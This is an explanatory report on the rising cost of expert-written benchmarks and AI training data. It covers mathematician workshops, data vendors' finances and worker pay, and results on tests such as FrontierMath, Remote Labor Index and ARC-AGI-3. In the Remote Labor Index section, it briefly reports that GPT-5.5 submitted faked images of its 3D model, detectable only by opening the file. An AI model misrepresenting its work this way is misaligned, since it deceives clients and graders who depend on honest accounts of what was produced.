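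The post also reported that, as far as its author knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems are for secondary-school students, most of whom would find FrontierMath impossible. One likely reason for the model's failure is that the olympiad requires a full proof, while FrontierMath requires only an answer. The time a human specialist needs to solve a problem is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a model.

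### The Berkeley meeting

FrontierMath's base set has three tiers, which Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes as undergraduate, graduate and research level. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 20% of the set, and Epoch AI started on a fourth tier of problems that would challenge even an academic mathematician. Participants tested their problems against o4-mini as they wrote them, and Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each one the model could not solve. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the answers from it.

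Progress was slow, so Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, to finish the job in a weekend. Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* dates the meeting to 17 and 18 May 2025. The participants worked in groups of six and tried to devise problems they could solve but o4-mini could not.

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, was one of the judges and a consultant to Epoch AI. He gave the model what he regarded as a good PhD-level problem. It spent about two minutes on the relevant literature, tried a simplified version of the problem, and correctly solved the original about ten minutes after he posed it. The next morning, Ono told the other participants that he had not been prepared for a model like this.

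By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that o4-mini failed. Thirty people had worked for two days, or six person-days per problem. The true figure may be higher, since some participants may have arrived with half-finished ideas. In 2022, postgraduate linguists working alone had needed about 26 minutes to fool a reading-comprehension model. At eight hours a day, the Berkeley mathematicians needed more than a hundred times as long per problem. The prizes for the ten problems would come to $75,000, before travel and the organisers' time.

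Ono and Yang Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, worried that people would trust o4-mini too much. Yang Hui He said it had mastered "proof by intimidation" because everything it writes sounds so confident. This complicates adversarial collection, where the question's author must decide whether the model has failed. Comparing final answers helps only if the author is sure of their own. When a confident solution disagrees with the key, it could reveal the author's mistake or lead them to abandon a correct answer.

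Tier 4 ended up with 50 problems, two of which are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The problem writers were paid to write problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, so its score on the tier is a poor measure of how hard the problems are for other models.

### Expertise, effort and time to saturation

| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
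| Released | November 2023 | January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Question writers | Experts in three sciences | Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics | More than 60 mathematicians |
| Size | 448, with 198 in Diamond | 2,500 | 300 |
| What is known about effort | Outsiders spent over 30 minutes per question | Reviewers spent 3 to 5 minutes per review | Specialists need hours or days per problem |
| Score near release | 39% | 9.4% | Under 2% |
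| Later score | 92% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 46.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, listed November 2026) | 40.3% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |

GPQA took about two years to saturate. The other two benchmarks had not saturated by the dates of their later scores in the table, but FrontierMath's scores rose faster than GPQA's, gaining about 38 percentage points in 13 months compared with 53 in 25 months. On these figures, hiring more specialised authors did not slow the rise in scores.

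Those rates mostly reflect when each test came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024, almost a year after GPQA but around the same time as FrontierMath and HLE. The percentages also aren't directly comparable. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA and close to zero on FrontierMath, and HLE scores started low because its organisers had removed the questions that models could answer.

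Comparing one model's scores on different tests is more informative. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA and 40% on FrontierMath. It scored 25% on a set of research tasks described in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had recruited 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, to write these tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, each of which would take at least three to five hours to solve. So in roughly the same sciences, at the same time, the model scored much lower on questions that demanded more from experts.

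Some of that gap comes from how OpenAI built the set. The scientists tried their draft tasks on the company's internal models and discarded or heavily changed the ones the models did well on. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the test to be biased against OpenAI's models. The format also differs. Each task is graded out of ten points using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and a model needs seven points to pass.

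Every research task also had at least two independent reviews, and a task was dropped if a reviewer and its author could not agree. OpenAI could do this because it had only a few hundred tasks to check, while the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had 13,000.

The table's effort row is the weakest part of the comparison because it mixes time spent answering questions with time spent reviewing them. It leaves out the time spent writing them, which is what a collector pays for. Writing time can differ greatly from the other two. HLE, for example, accepted questions based on contributors' own laboratory experience, including unpublished results. Such a question may take its author a few minutes to write, but an outside reviewer may have no way to check the answer.

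The number of participants in these projects also doesn't measure how many qualified people there were. In most academic subjects, there seems to have been no shortage of willing question writers in 2025. After HLE's launch, its organisers reopened submissions and received thousands more questions, which they judged similar in difficulty and quality to the old ones. They also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that would keep adding questions. Research mathematics was closer to running out of qualified writers. According to Scientific American, only a small group of people in the world could write Tier 4 problems, and by the end of the Berkeley weekend the participants were discussing a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians could not solve.

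## What expert data costs, 2023 to 2026

The Berkeley mathematicians were writing a few dozen problems for a nonprofit. AI developers buy expert work on a much larger scale, mostly through expert data vendors, which recruit professionals and sell the questions, answers, grading and task environments those professionals produce. This work usually pays far more per hour than crowdwork did. But hourly pay is only part of the cost of a usable item, and the other parts can grow while pay stays flat or falls.

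### The vendors

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are three of the largest vendors. Their competitors include Turing, Handshake AI, Invisible and micro1.

Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring site that used AI interviews to match software engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers wanted professionals to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's investigation *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Its annualised revenue, which projects a recent month over a full year, passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

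Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies therefore paid a single vendor about $560 million in six months, which is a minimum for their total spending on expert data. The Information published the figures from a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

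Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so customers pay roughly $1.50 for each dollar an expert receives. Its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If contractor pay still made up nearly all of its direct costs by then, customers would pay about $2.27 for each dollar of expert pay. Mercor attributes the forecast partly to a different mix of business, so the price of the same work may not rise that much.

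Surge AI's finances are harder to measure because most figures come from analysts and unnamed sources. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded the company in 2020 without outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, put its annual revenue above $1 billion as it sought its first outside funding at a $15 billion valuation. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives its 2025 revenue as $1.4 billion. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that about a dozen AI laboratories account for most of the company's growth.

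Scale AI's market position weakened after Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion and hired its founder in June 2025. Other developers had to decide whether to share their training plans with a company that a competitor half owned, and OpenAI was soon phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale's revenue still rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, but it was shifting investment from data labelling to building AI applications for large companies and governments (Forbes, 2026, *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*). In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Because Meta's stake had already driven customers away, the cuts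 are weak evidence that laboratories want less expert data.

The vendors' workforce figures count different things. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 people, or 0.6% of that network, work through the company in a given week. Sacra estimates that Surge has about 50,000 contractors. Scale advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. The largest figures probably include many people who signed up but have had little or no paid work.

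### From answers to rubrics

Early chatbots learned partly from answers that contractors wrote and from contractors' ratings of the chatbots' own answers. 凤凰网's investigation reports that by 2025, people in the industry worried that this approach was reaching its limit. It had produced models that sounded intelligent but were often too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result, which lets a model improve by trial and error. There is no equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field must contain.

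The product is a rubric for grading open-ended answers. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) describes how one is made. A professional submits a task from their own work, along with a reference answer. A language model drafts a rubric from both. The professional, or another expert, then rewrites the draft as statements that are clearly true or false of any answer, and gives each a weight from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the field reviews every criterion, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. When a model attempts the task, a second model grades the attempt against the rubric, guided by examples of expert grading.

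The test has 1,346 tasks with an average of 17 criteria each, so the reviewing experts had about 23,000 criteria to check. Judging a long answer used to mean reading it and forming an opinion. Most of the work of judging now happens before the model answers, and nobody has to repeat it for the next model.

Experts can still be useful for writing rubrics after a model writes better answers than they do. Suppose a lawyer has to review a supply contract that puts no limit on one party's liability. The model may write a clearer and more thorough memo than the lawyer would, but the lawyer can still know that any acceptable memo must point out the missing limit, and can write that criterion in a minute. The lawyer can also read several of the model's memos first and include the best point from each, so that the rubric requires more than any single memo contains.

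A model that learns by imitating a lawyer's memos tends to write memos about as good as the lawyer's. If the lawyer writes a rubric instead, the model can write thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that score highest, including some the lawyer could not have written. So the developer can get more from an hour of the lawyer's time, even though the model is now the better writer.

A rubric works only as long as the expert writing it knows what matters. If the model finds a sound legal argument that the lawyer didn't think of, the model gets no credit for it and may be penalised. The model also has little left to learn from a rubric once it satisfies every criterion. *Xpertbench* told its experts to aim for tasks that leading models would probably fail, and the best model scored about 66%.

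Some laboratories ask for rubrics only on tasks that their model cannot yet do. Vendors then ask workers for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail, which is a commercial form of adversarial data collection. One retail specialist, who was trying to stump models by having them build stock management dashboards, told 凤凰网 that it was much harder than it sounded. Models often fail in unexpected places. A model that can solve advanced physics problems may tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that don't connect.

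Vendors also sell task environments, which are simulated workplaces for a model to practise in. Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers, teachers or consultants play the staff of an invented company, with their own email, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more files about a piece of business, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. One worker remembered spending 16-hour days producing them. A second team uses the files to devise tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents.

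An environment costs a lot to build, but the cost is spread over every task set in it. If the files for an invented company cost $30,000, they add $3,000 to the cost of each task when there are ten tasks, but only $100 when there are 300. The writers can also make the tasks harder later without inventing another company.

### What experts earn

Advertised pay differs more between platforms than between fields. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists the median hourly rate that each platform advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

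| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of the gap comes from hiring in different countries. For law, medicine and finance together, the highest-paying platform advertised 25 times as much as the lowest-paying one across all listings, but 12.5 times as much among jobs open to US residents. For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90. Individual listings go higher, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a ceiling of $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics.

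These are advertised rates, and the listings don't show how many paid hours the work will provide. Mercor's accounts allow a rough estimate. Two-thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, or about $525 per person per week when divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks. EconoTimes gives Mercor's average rate in October as $110 an hour, so $525 would pay for less than five hours a week. The higher revenue in June would pay for about eight. Even if the true average rate is only $50, the June revenue would pay for about 17 hours a week, so this is part-time work for most people.

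In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay crowdworkers $15 an hour. Mercor's average is about seven times that, mostly because different kinds of people now do the work. Workers describe pay falling within Mercor's projects.

凤凰网's investigation drew on interviews with more than 30 workers from different parts of the industry. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who had lost work to AI, found Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement that promised at least $45 an hour for copywriting. A software interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV, and she then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project was to write sample requests, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

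A later project was nearly identical, except that she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. It paid $8 an hour less. Almost every Mercor worker in the investigation reported that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. The company replaced people who could not keep up. The time limit for the retail specialist's dashboard tasks fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

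People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so these accounts may overstate how common the cuts are. But they fit a labour market with plenty of applicants. In August 2025 Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, had over 16% fewer postings than a year before and 26% more applications per posting. Workers at Mercor begged managers for more tasks and raced each other to claim them. The people in short supply are those who can stump the model within the time allowed. If educated people were scarce in general, a vendor could hardly cut their pay while asking more of them.

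### The cost of one usable item

A buyer pays for every submission, including the ones that turn out to be useless. Leaving aside the vendor's margin,

cost per usable item = (hourly pay × hours per submission + checking per submission) / share of submissions that survive

The share that survives depends on the yield, which falls as models improve (see the calculation in the first section). The hypothetical figures below compare two projects that differ in all four parts of the formula.

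| | Earlier project | Later project |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $100 | $80 |
| Hours to write a submission | 2 | 4 |
| Checking per submission | $100 (one expert for an hour) | $240 (two experts for 90 minutes each) |
| Total per submission | $300 | $560 |
| Share that survives | 50% | 20% |
| Cost per usable item | $600 | $2,800 |

Pay falls by a fifth, but the cost of a usable item more than quadruples, mostly because the survival rate is lower. If only the survival rate had changed, a usable item in the earlier project would have cost $1,500. With a markup like Mercor's, the customer in the later project would pay about $4,200.

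Shorter time limits can also raise the cost of each usable item. Suppose the retail specialist earned $50 an hour, each submission needed $100 of checking, and half of the submissions passed. Cutting the limit from eight hours to three and a half lowers the cost of a submission from $500 to $275. But if fewer than 27.5% of the rushed submissions pass, each usable item costs more than the original $1,000.

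Recorded hours may also be lower than the hours people work. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues disappear from a project the day after they mentioned going over the time limit. He started switching off the monitoring software while he read the instructions, and when he ran out of time he finished the task unpaid. A manager who looked only at the logs would conclude that the tasks took less time than they did, and might cut the limit again.

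Time pressure makes checking more expensive as well. The vendors sell verified human expertise and forbid workers to use AI. But after the retail specialist's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the software and asked chatbots how to change her request so that they would fail it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Employees of the data companies say filtering out such material is a constant struggle.

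The privacy group noyb has challenged the monitoring meant to prevent this. In October 2026 it filed five complaints in four European countries over screen monitoring and identity checks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Scale rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them.

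Public projects give some idea of actual costs per item, from about $1 for Adversarial NLI to the $7,500 that Epoch AI offered for each problem o4-mini could not solve. These amounts are hard to compare because prizes don't include the cost of reviewing or organisers' time, and many academics contribute for credit or out of interest. The mathematicians at a 2026 workshop in Leipzig, for instance, worked unpaid.

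Public figures for commercial work leave out most of the formula. The revenue reports on Mercor, Surge and Scale don't include the number of items delivered, the hours each one took or the share that customers rejected. *Xpertbench*, a published test, also leaves its rejection rate unclear, because the researchers selected its 1,346 tasks from an initial pool described only as "over 1,000" submissions. The claim that usable items are getting more expensive therefore rests on the logic of the formula and a handful of academic projects. It is probably right for items that the best models must get wrong, but the public figures on vendors are too incomplete to show a price trend.

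### Does the rising cost matter?

On a pessimistic view, cost and delay will make it impractical to collect data from human experts. The host of an Epoch AI podcast raised this with Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, who develops new tests there. The host pointed out that tests now cost millions of dollars to build and that even the good ones last only a year or two. A test that takes six months to write might be saturated before anyone can use it.

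Adamczewski had a similar experience while building MirrorCode, a test in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models could complete many of his early tasks before he released the test, although he had tried to allow for the models improving.

Neither Adamczewski nor Burnham thought human-built tests were doomed. Adamczewski agreed that tests become more expensive as models take on more impressive tasks, but argued that knowing what the models can do also becomes more important. If every existing test were saturated, he said, there would be a huge premium on having the only one that wasn't. He suspected that "costs and benefits might keep pace with one another". Burnham suggested judging benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that standard, a $5 million test is cheap for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, because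 it costs 0.05% of that revenue.

Burnham also defended tests that saturate early. If a model scores 100% on the day a test comes out, people still learn something definite about what it can do. He cited GPQA as an expensive test that was worth its cost because it lasted about two years.

Burnham's advice on delay was to try a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. Adamczewski thought that larger teams could do much of the work in parallel and that AI would speed up the remainder. He guessed that AI already made him twice as fast, but he was very unsure. Some steps are hard to divide among more people. Burnham reviews every problem in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems himself, and he said the main bottleneck there was coming up with suitable ones.

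Their argument is persuasive for tests that a large AI company wants and can pay for. Universities and independent testers don't have that company's revenue, so they have to work on a smaller scale or take AI companies' money, as with FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. As costs rise, there could therefore be plenty of hard tests but few that are independent of the companies whose models they measure.

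The argument also doesn't apply directly to training data. A test can be worth its price for what people learn from it, even if the result is disappointing, but a developer who buys training items needs them to improve the model more than spending the money on something else, such as computing power, would have.

Nobody has yet tested models properly on a great deal of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests to the US government's list of occupations and found that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations had any covered task, compared with five of seven in law. Mercor sells tests of this kind, and it describes the result as provisional. It also left out saturated tests and capped the number per job family, which made coverage look lower than it is. But even a much smaller gap would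 leave room for many new tests written by nurses, court clerks and legal secretaries, who are far more numerous than research mathematicians and cost far less to hire. A bigger budget helps less in research mathematics, because so few people can write the problems.

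## Specialists try to write questions that models fail, 2026

In spring 2026, 49 research mathematicians tried to write questions that the leading AI models would get wrong. They produced 100, and by the end of September models had solved all but one. Over roughly the same period, students, freelancers and game designers supplied items that most models initially failed. So whether a developer can still find suitable annotators depends a lot on the kind of item it wants.

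### The Leipzig workshop

Thirty-five of the mathematicians met at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig from 11 to 13 May, and the other 14 contributed from elsewhere. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each question needed one well-defined answer, such as a number or a formula, that nobody could realistically guess, and it could not ask for a proof. Contributors could use a computer to find the answer, but the difficulty had to come from more than a long calculation. They also could not rely on unpublished work, since the organisers did not want a model to fail just because it had never seen the source material.

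One of the shorter questions asks how many ways there are to arrange the numbers 1 to 20 so that exactly 30 pairs are out of order and two particular patterns never appear.

A contributor entered a question and its answer on a website, and five models from different companies each tried it once, without web search or the ability to run code. The site accepted the question if at most three of the five got it right. The contributor then had to write out a full solution, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in the answer. Many contributors kept revising questions that had already passed.

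The organisers tested the finished set in four stages. In stages 2 and 3, a model got credit for a question if any of its attempts was right.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per question | Best model's score | Questions no model had yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | Five leading models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 (GPT-5.5) | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 75 (GPT-5.5) | 16 |
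| 3 | 2 June | GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 3 | 88 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | Seven newer models, two of them also in a "Pro" mode | 1 | 91 (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 1 |

The last column falls so quickly partly because it pools every attempt by every model. The share of individual attempts that were correct rose more slowly, from 52% for GPT-5.5 in stage 2 to 79% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 91% for GPT-6 Astra. Luck and the number of tries also affected which questions the models solved. Four of the questions went unsolved in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 tries each.

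The September scores may also be slightly too high. The questions, though not their answers, had been public since June, and the newer models had probably been trained on some of the contributors' recent papers.

Stump and colleagues concluded that writing exercise-style questions from published research "has reached its limits" for the best models, but thought such questions could still show differences between weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, solved only 41 in September, though it could not run code and often gave no answer.

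The mathematicians made mistakes as well. After the workshop, an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical flaws in the submissions. The mathematicians revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three others. During stages 2 and 3 the mathematicians corrected four more answers, three of which then matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. GPT-5.5 Pro still failed 12 questions after the corrections, so three of its 15 apparent failures were errors in the answer key.

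### How much the format mattered

The loose filter explains the scores in stage 1. A question could pass even if GPT-5.5 and two other models answered it correctly, so GPT-5.5's score of 44 is little evidence of what the mathematicians could have done against a stricter rule. If the organisers had required all five models to fail, only the 41 unsolved questions would have survived. But the filter doesn't explain the later results, because the newer models did well on those 41 too. GPT-6 Astra missed nine of the 100 questions in September, so it must have solved at least 32 of the 41, with one attempt at each.

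One attempt is also a weak test of whether a model can solve a question. Nine days after stage 1, three of the same models solved 25 of the 41 questions when they had 20 tries each. A collector who pays for every question that a model fails once will pay for many that the model can solve.

The answer format probably mattered more than the filter. It ruled out proofs, and it ruled out judgments about which problems are interesting or which definitions are useful, so it left out much of what research mathematicians do. Questions with a definite answer also suit a model that can experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code, although the organisers had asked for questions that were not mainly about computation. (The second run also used a higher effort setting, which may account for some of the gain.)

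The ban on unpublished work took away the experts' most obvious advantage. Stump and colleagues call it a "notable constraint" and say that many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research. Contributors to the second batch of First Proof could do so, and the leading models they tried beforehand solved none of their ten problems.

That comparison can't separate the two rules, because First Proof both allowed unpublished work and asked for proofs. A result from physics hints that novelty alone is not enough to make models fail. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right, and all 50 had definite final answers. Both results fit my reading that short answers help models a lot, which would be risky to conclude from one field alone.

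Allowing unpublished work would also have made answers harder to check, as with some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The author's advantage from such work lasts only until the paper comes out.

The other unknown is how much effort the questions took. The 35 people in Leipzig spent about 105 person-days at the workshop, including time for talks and discussion. That is roughly nine person-days for each of the 12 questions GPT-5.5 Pro failed, compared with six for each o4-mini failure at the Berkeley meeting a year earlier. The Leipzig figure excludes contributors who worked from elsewhere. Still, the increase is fairly small given how much stronger the model was, especially as the Leipzig group had not been asked to beat GPT-5.5 Pro or paid $7,500 for doing so.

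The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best models now rarely fail short-answer exercises based on published mathematics. It provides little evidence about what the same people could do if they had more time, used their own research and were allowed to ask for proofs.

### Burnham's four conditions

A week before the workshop, Greg Burnham had reached a similar conclusion about reasoning tests in general. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he described the usual recipe as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can complete in several hours. He called this recipe obsolete and gave GPQA as the typical casualty. Test makers, he argued, now have to give up at least one of four conditions:

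- **Text only.** Burnham thought models were still worse at reasoning about images and space than about text.
- **Short tasks.** A test could have a model play a long run of games, to see whether it improves with practice as people do, or build a very large piece of software.
- **Easy grading.** Test makers could enter AI work in existing human competitions. Official judges had already graded AI proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Burnham suggested trying law reviews and short-story contests next.
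- **Expert human superiority.** A test can pose problems that no person has solved, provided there is some way to check a solution.

The Leipzig questions met all four conditions, so the results fit his diagnosis well. He thought each alternative had plenty of room left but would take more time and money.

Burnham's example of an image test took little work to make, though. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, then gave models the instruction manual and asked them to identify the step in which each part first appears. The best model scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that a person could do the whole task in well under half an hour. Burnham thought one person could still make an interesting visual test in a week. Anyone who can follow assembly instructions can write the answer key, so there is no shortage of annotators for a test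 like this.

People can also still find trick questions that models fail. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one of Burnham's favourite grade-school problems, and some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Burnham said such failures were becoming harder to find, and he doubted they mattered much in practice.

### Questions written by students

Students in a course at Peking University wrote questions that seem to meet all four of Burnham's conditions, and models still failed them. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how 85 undergraduates in subjects such as law, history and literature wrote the 256 questions of QuestBench. The answers are public and mostly short, but finding them takes a long search through specialised sources.

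One question asks for the document number of an American government record from the Cuban missile crisis. The record concerns a meeting between the television reporter John Scali and a Soviet intelligence officer at a Washington restaurant on 26 October 1962. Models often found the right volume of diplomatic papers but picked a neighbouring memorandum about the same two men.

The organisers first removed questions that a baseline model with web search could easily answer. Students then reviewed the rest in three rounds, with two reviewers in each. The first pair had to independently find authoritative sources for the answer, the second pair checked the grading criteria, and the third pair looked for shortcuts, such as a web page that gave the answer directly.

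GPT-5.5 did best, passing 57.58% of the questions it was scored on. Those were probably a subset of the 256 questions, because no whole number of passes out of 256 gives that percentage. Four other systems, most of them older, seem to have answered the full set. For half of the questions, none of the four gave a passing answer. In about a third of their failures, the systems never found the relevant source. In another quarter, they found part of the evidence and guessed the rest.

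Some of the failures are debatable. One law question asked for the name of a crime, and the answer key accepted only one exact wording from the statute. Models that found the right article but gave a similar or updated name lost the point, though a lawyer might well accept their answer.

QuestBench doesn't really contradict Burnham, who was writing about reasoning tests. The students needed to know which archive, edition or version of a law to trust, not to reason better than the models. Advanced undergraduates often know this about their own subject, and a university has many more of them than research mathematicians. But the supply of such questions depends on models remaining poor at searching obscure sources, and GPT-5.5 was already far ahead of the older systems, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest, passed under 8%.

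### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of writing hard questions by using past projects bought from freelancers, which were not chosen to defeat a model. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and each includes the client's instructions, the input files and the finished work.

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each existing work sample. They collected 550 projects for about $22,500, then reduced these to a set of 240 after extensive filtering and a few additions from other sources. The original work had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. This is a very cheap way to get a difficult item compared with paying $7,500 for a mathematics problem.

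Grading takes a lot of human time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every criterion and still look unprofessional. They instead had people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each project and took about 11 minutes each, or roughly 137 hours for every model tested. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, though the researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

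In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were easy to spot, such as corrupted files, drawings made of crude shapes, and videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much better results in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, twice the score of the next model, according to 凤凰网. Part of the gain came from a better setup. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, The Decoder reports. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

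The best score on a test that models almost always failed has risen to about two in five in just over a year. Models still fail often, but human graders are needed to find the failures. AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three when the Center for AI Safety tried them in July, 凤凰网 reports. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

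### Puzzles that untrained people can solve

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of moves, and must work out the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so neither people nor models can draw on specialist knowledge.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the foundation checked that people could solve its games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore means that some people solved each one, though most people might fail the hardest.

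A model's score on a level depends on how many moves it makes compared with a fairly typical successful human:

level score = (human moves / model moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as a human scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number, so a model that finished every level as slowly as allowed would still score 4%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch in March 2026, scored 0.5%, which means it finished very few levels.

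By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

People disagree about which score to use. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the higher September score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. This seems fair, since it gives the model memory without telling it how to play, and human players remember their earlier reasoning too. But the foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because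 at launch a specially built one raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and made no difference on another.

On either score, the gap between models and untrained people closed quickly. Almost anyone could test the games, but inventing them took skill. The foundation set up its own game studio, and its designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one. Every game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, so the shortage was of game ideas rather than testers.

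### How quickly the gaps close

Models still fail some ordinary office tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, built a test from tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria in October. The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The staff could write these tasks without being cleverer than the models, because they only had to know their own jobs well enough to recognise good work.

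This makes the shortage very uneven. It is most severe for short, text-only reasoning questions in subjects like mathematics, where experts' main advantage over models used to be solving harder problems. It is much milder where people know things that models don't easily find, or can recognize unacceptable work. In those areas, effort shifts from writing questions to grading answers.

The milder areas may not stay that way for long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, then to 41.3% in about four more. The ARC Prize Foundation released its second set of puzzles in March 2025 and its third a year later. Within six months of its release, a model had nearly solved the third set on the adapted setup. If the next set also takes a year to build, the foundation will spend about half of that year without a test that the best models fail.

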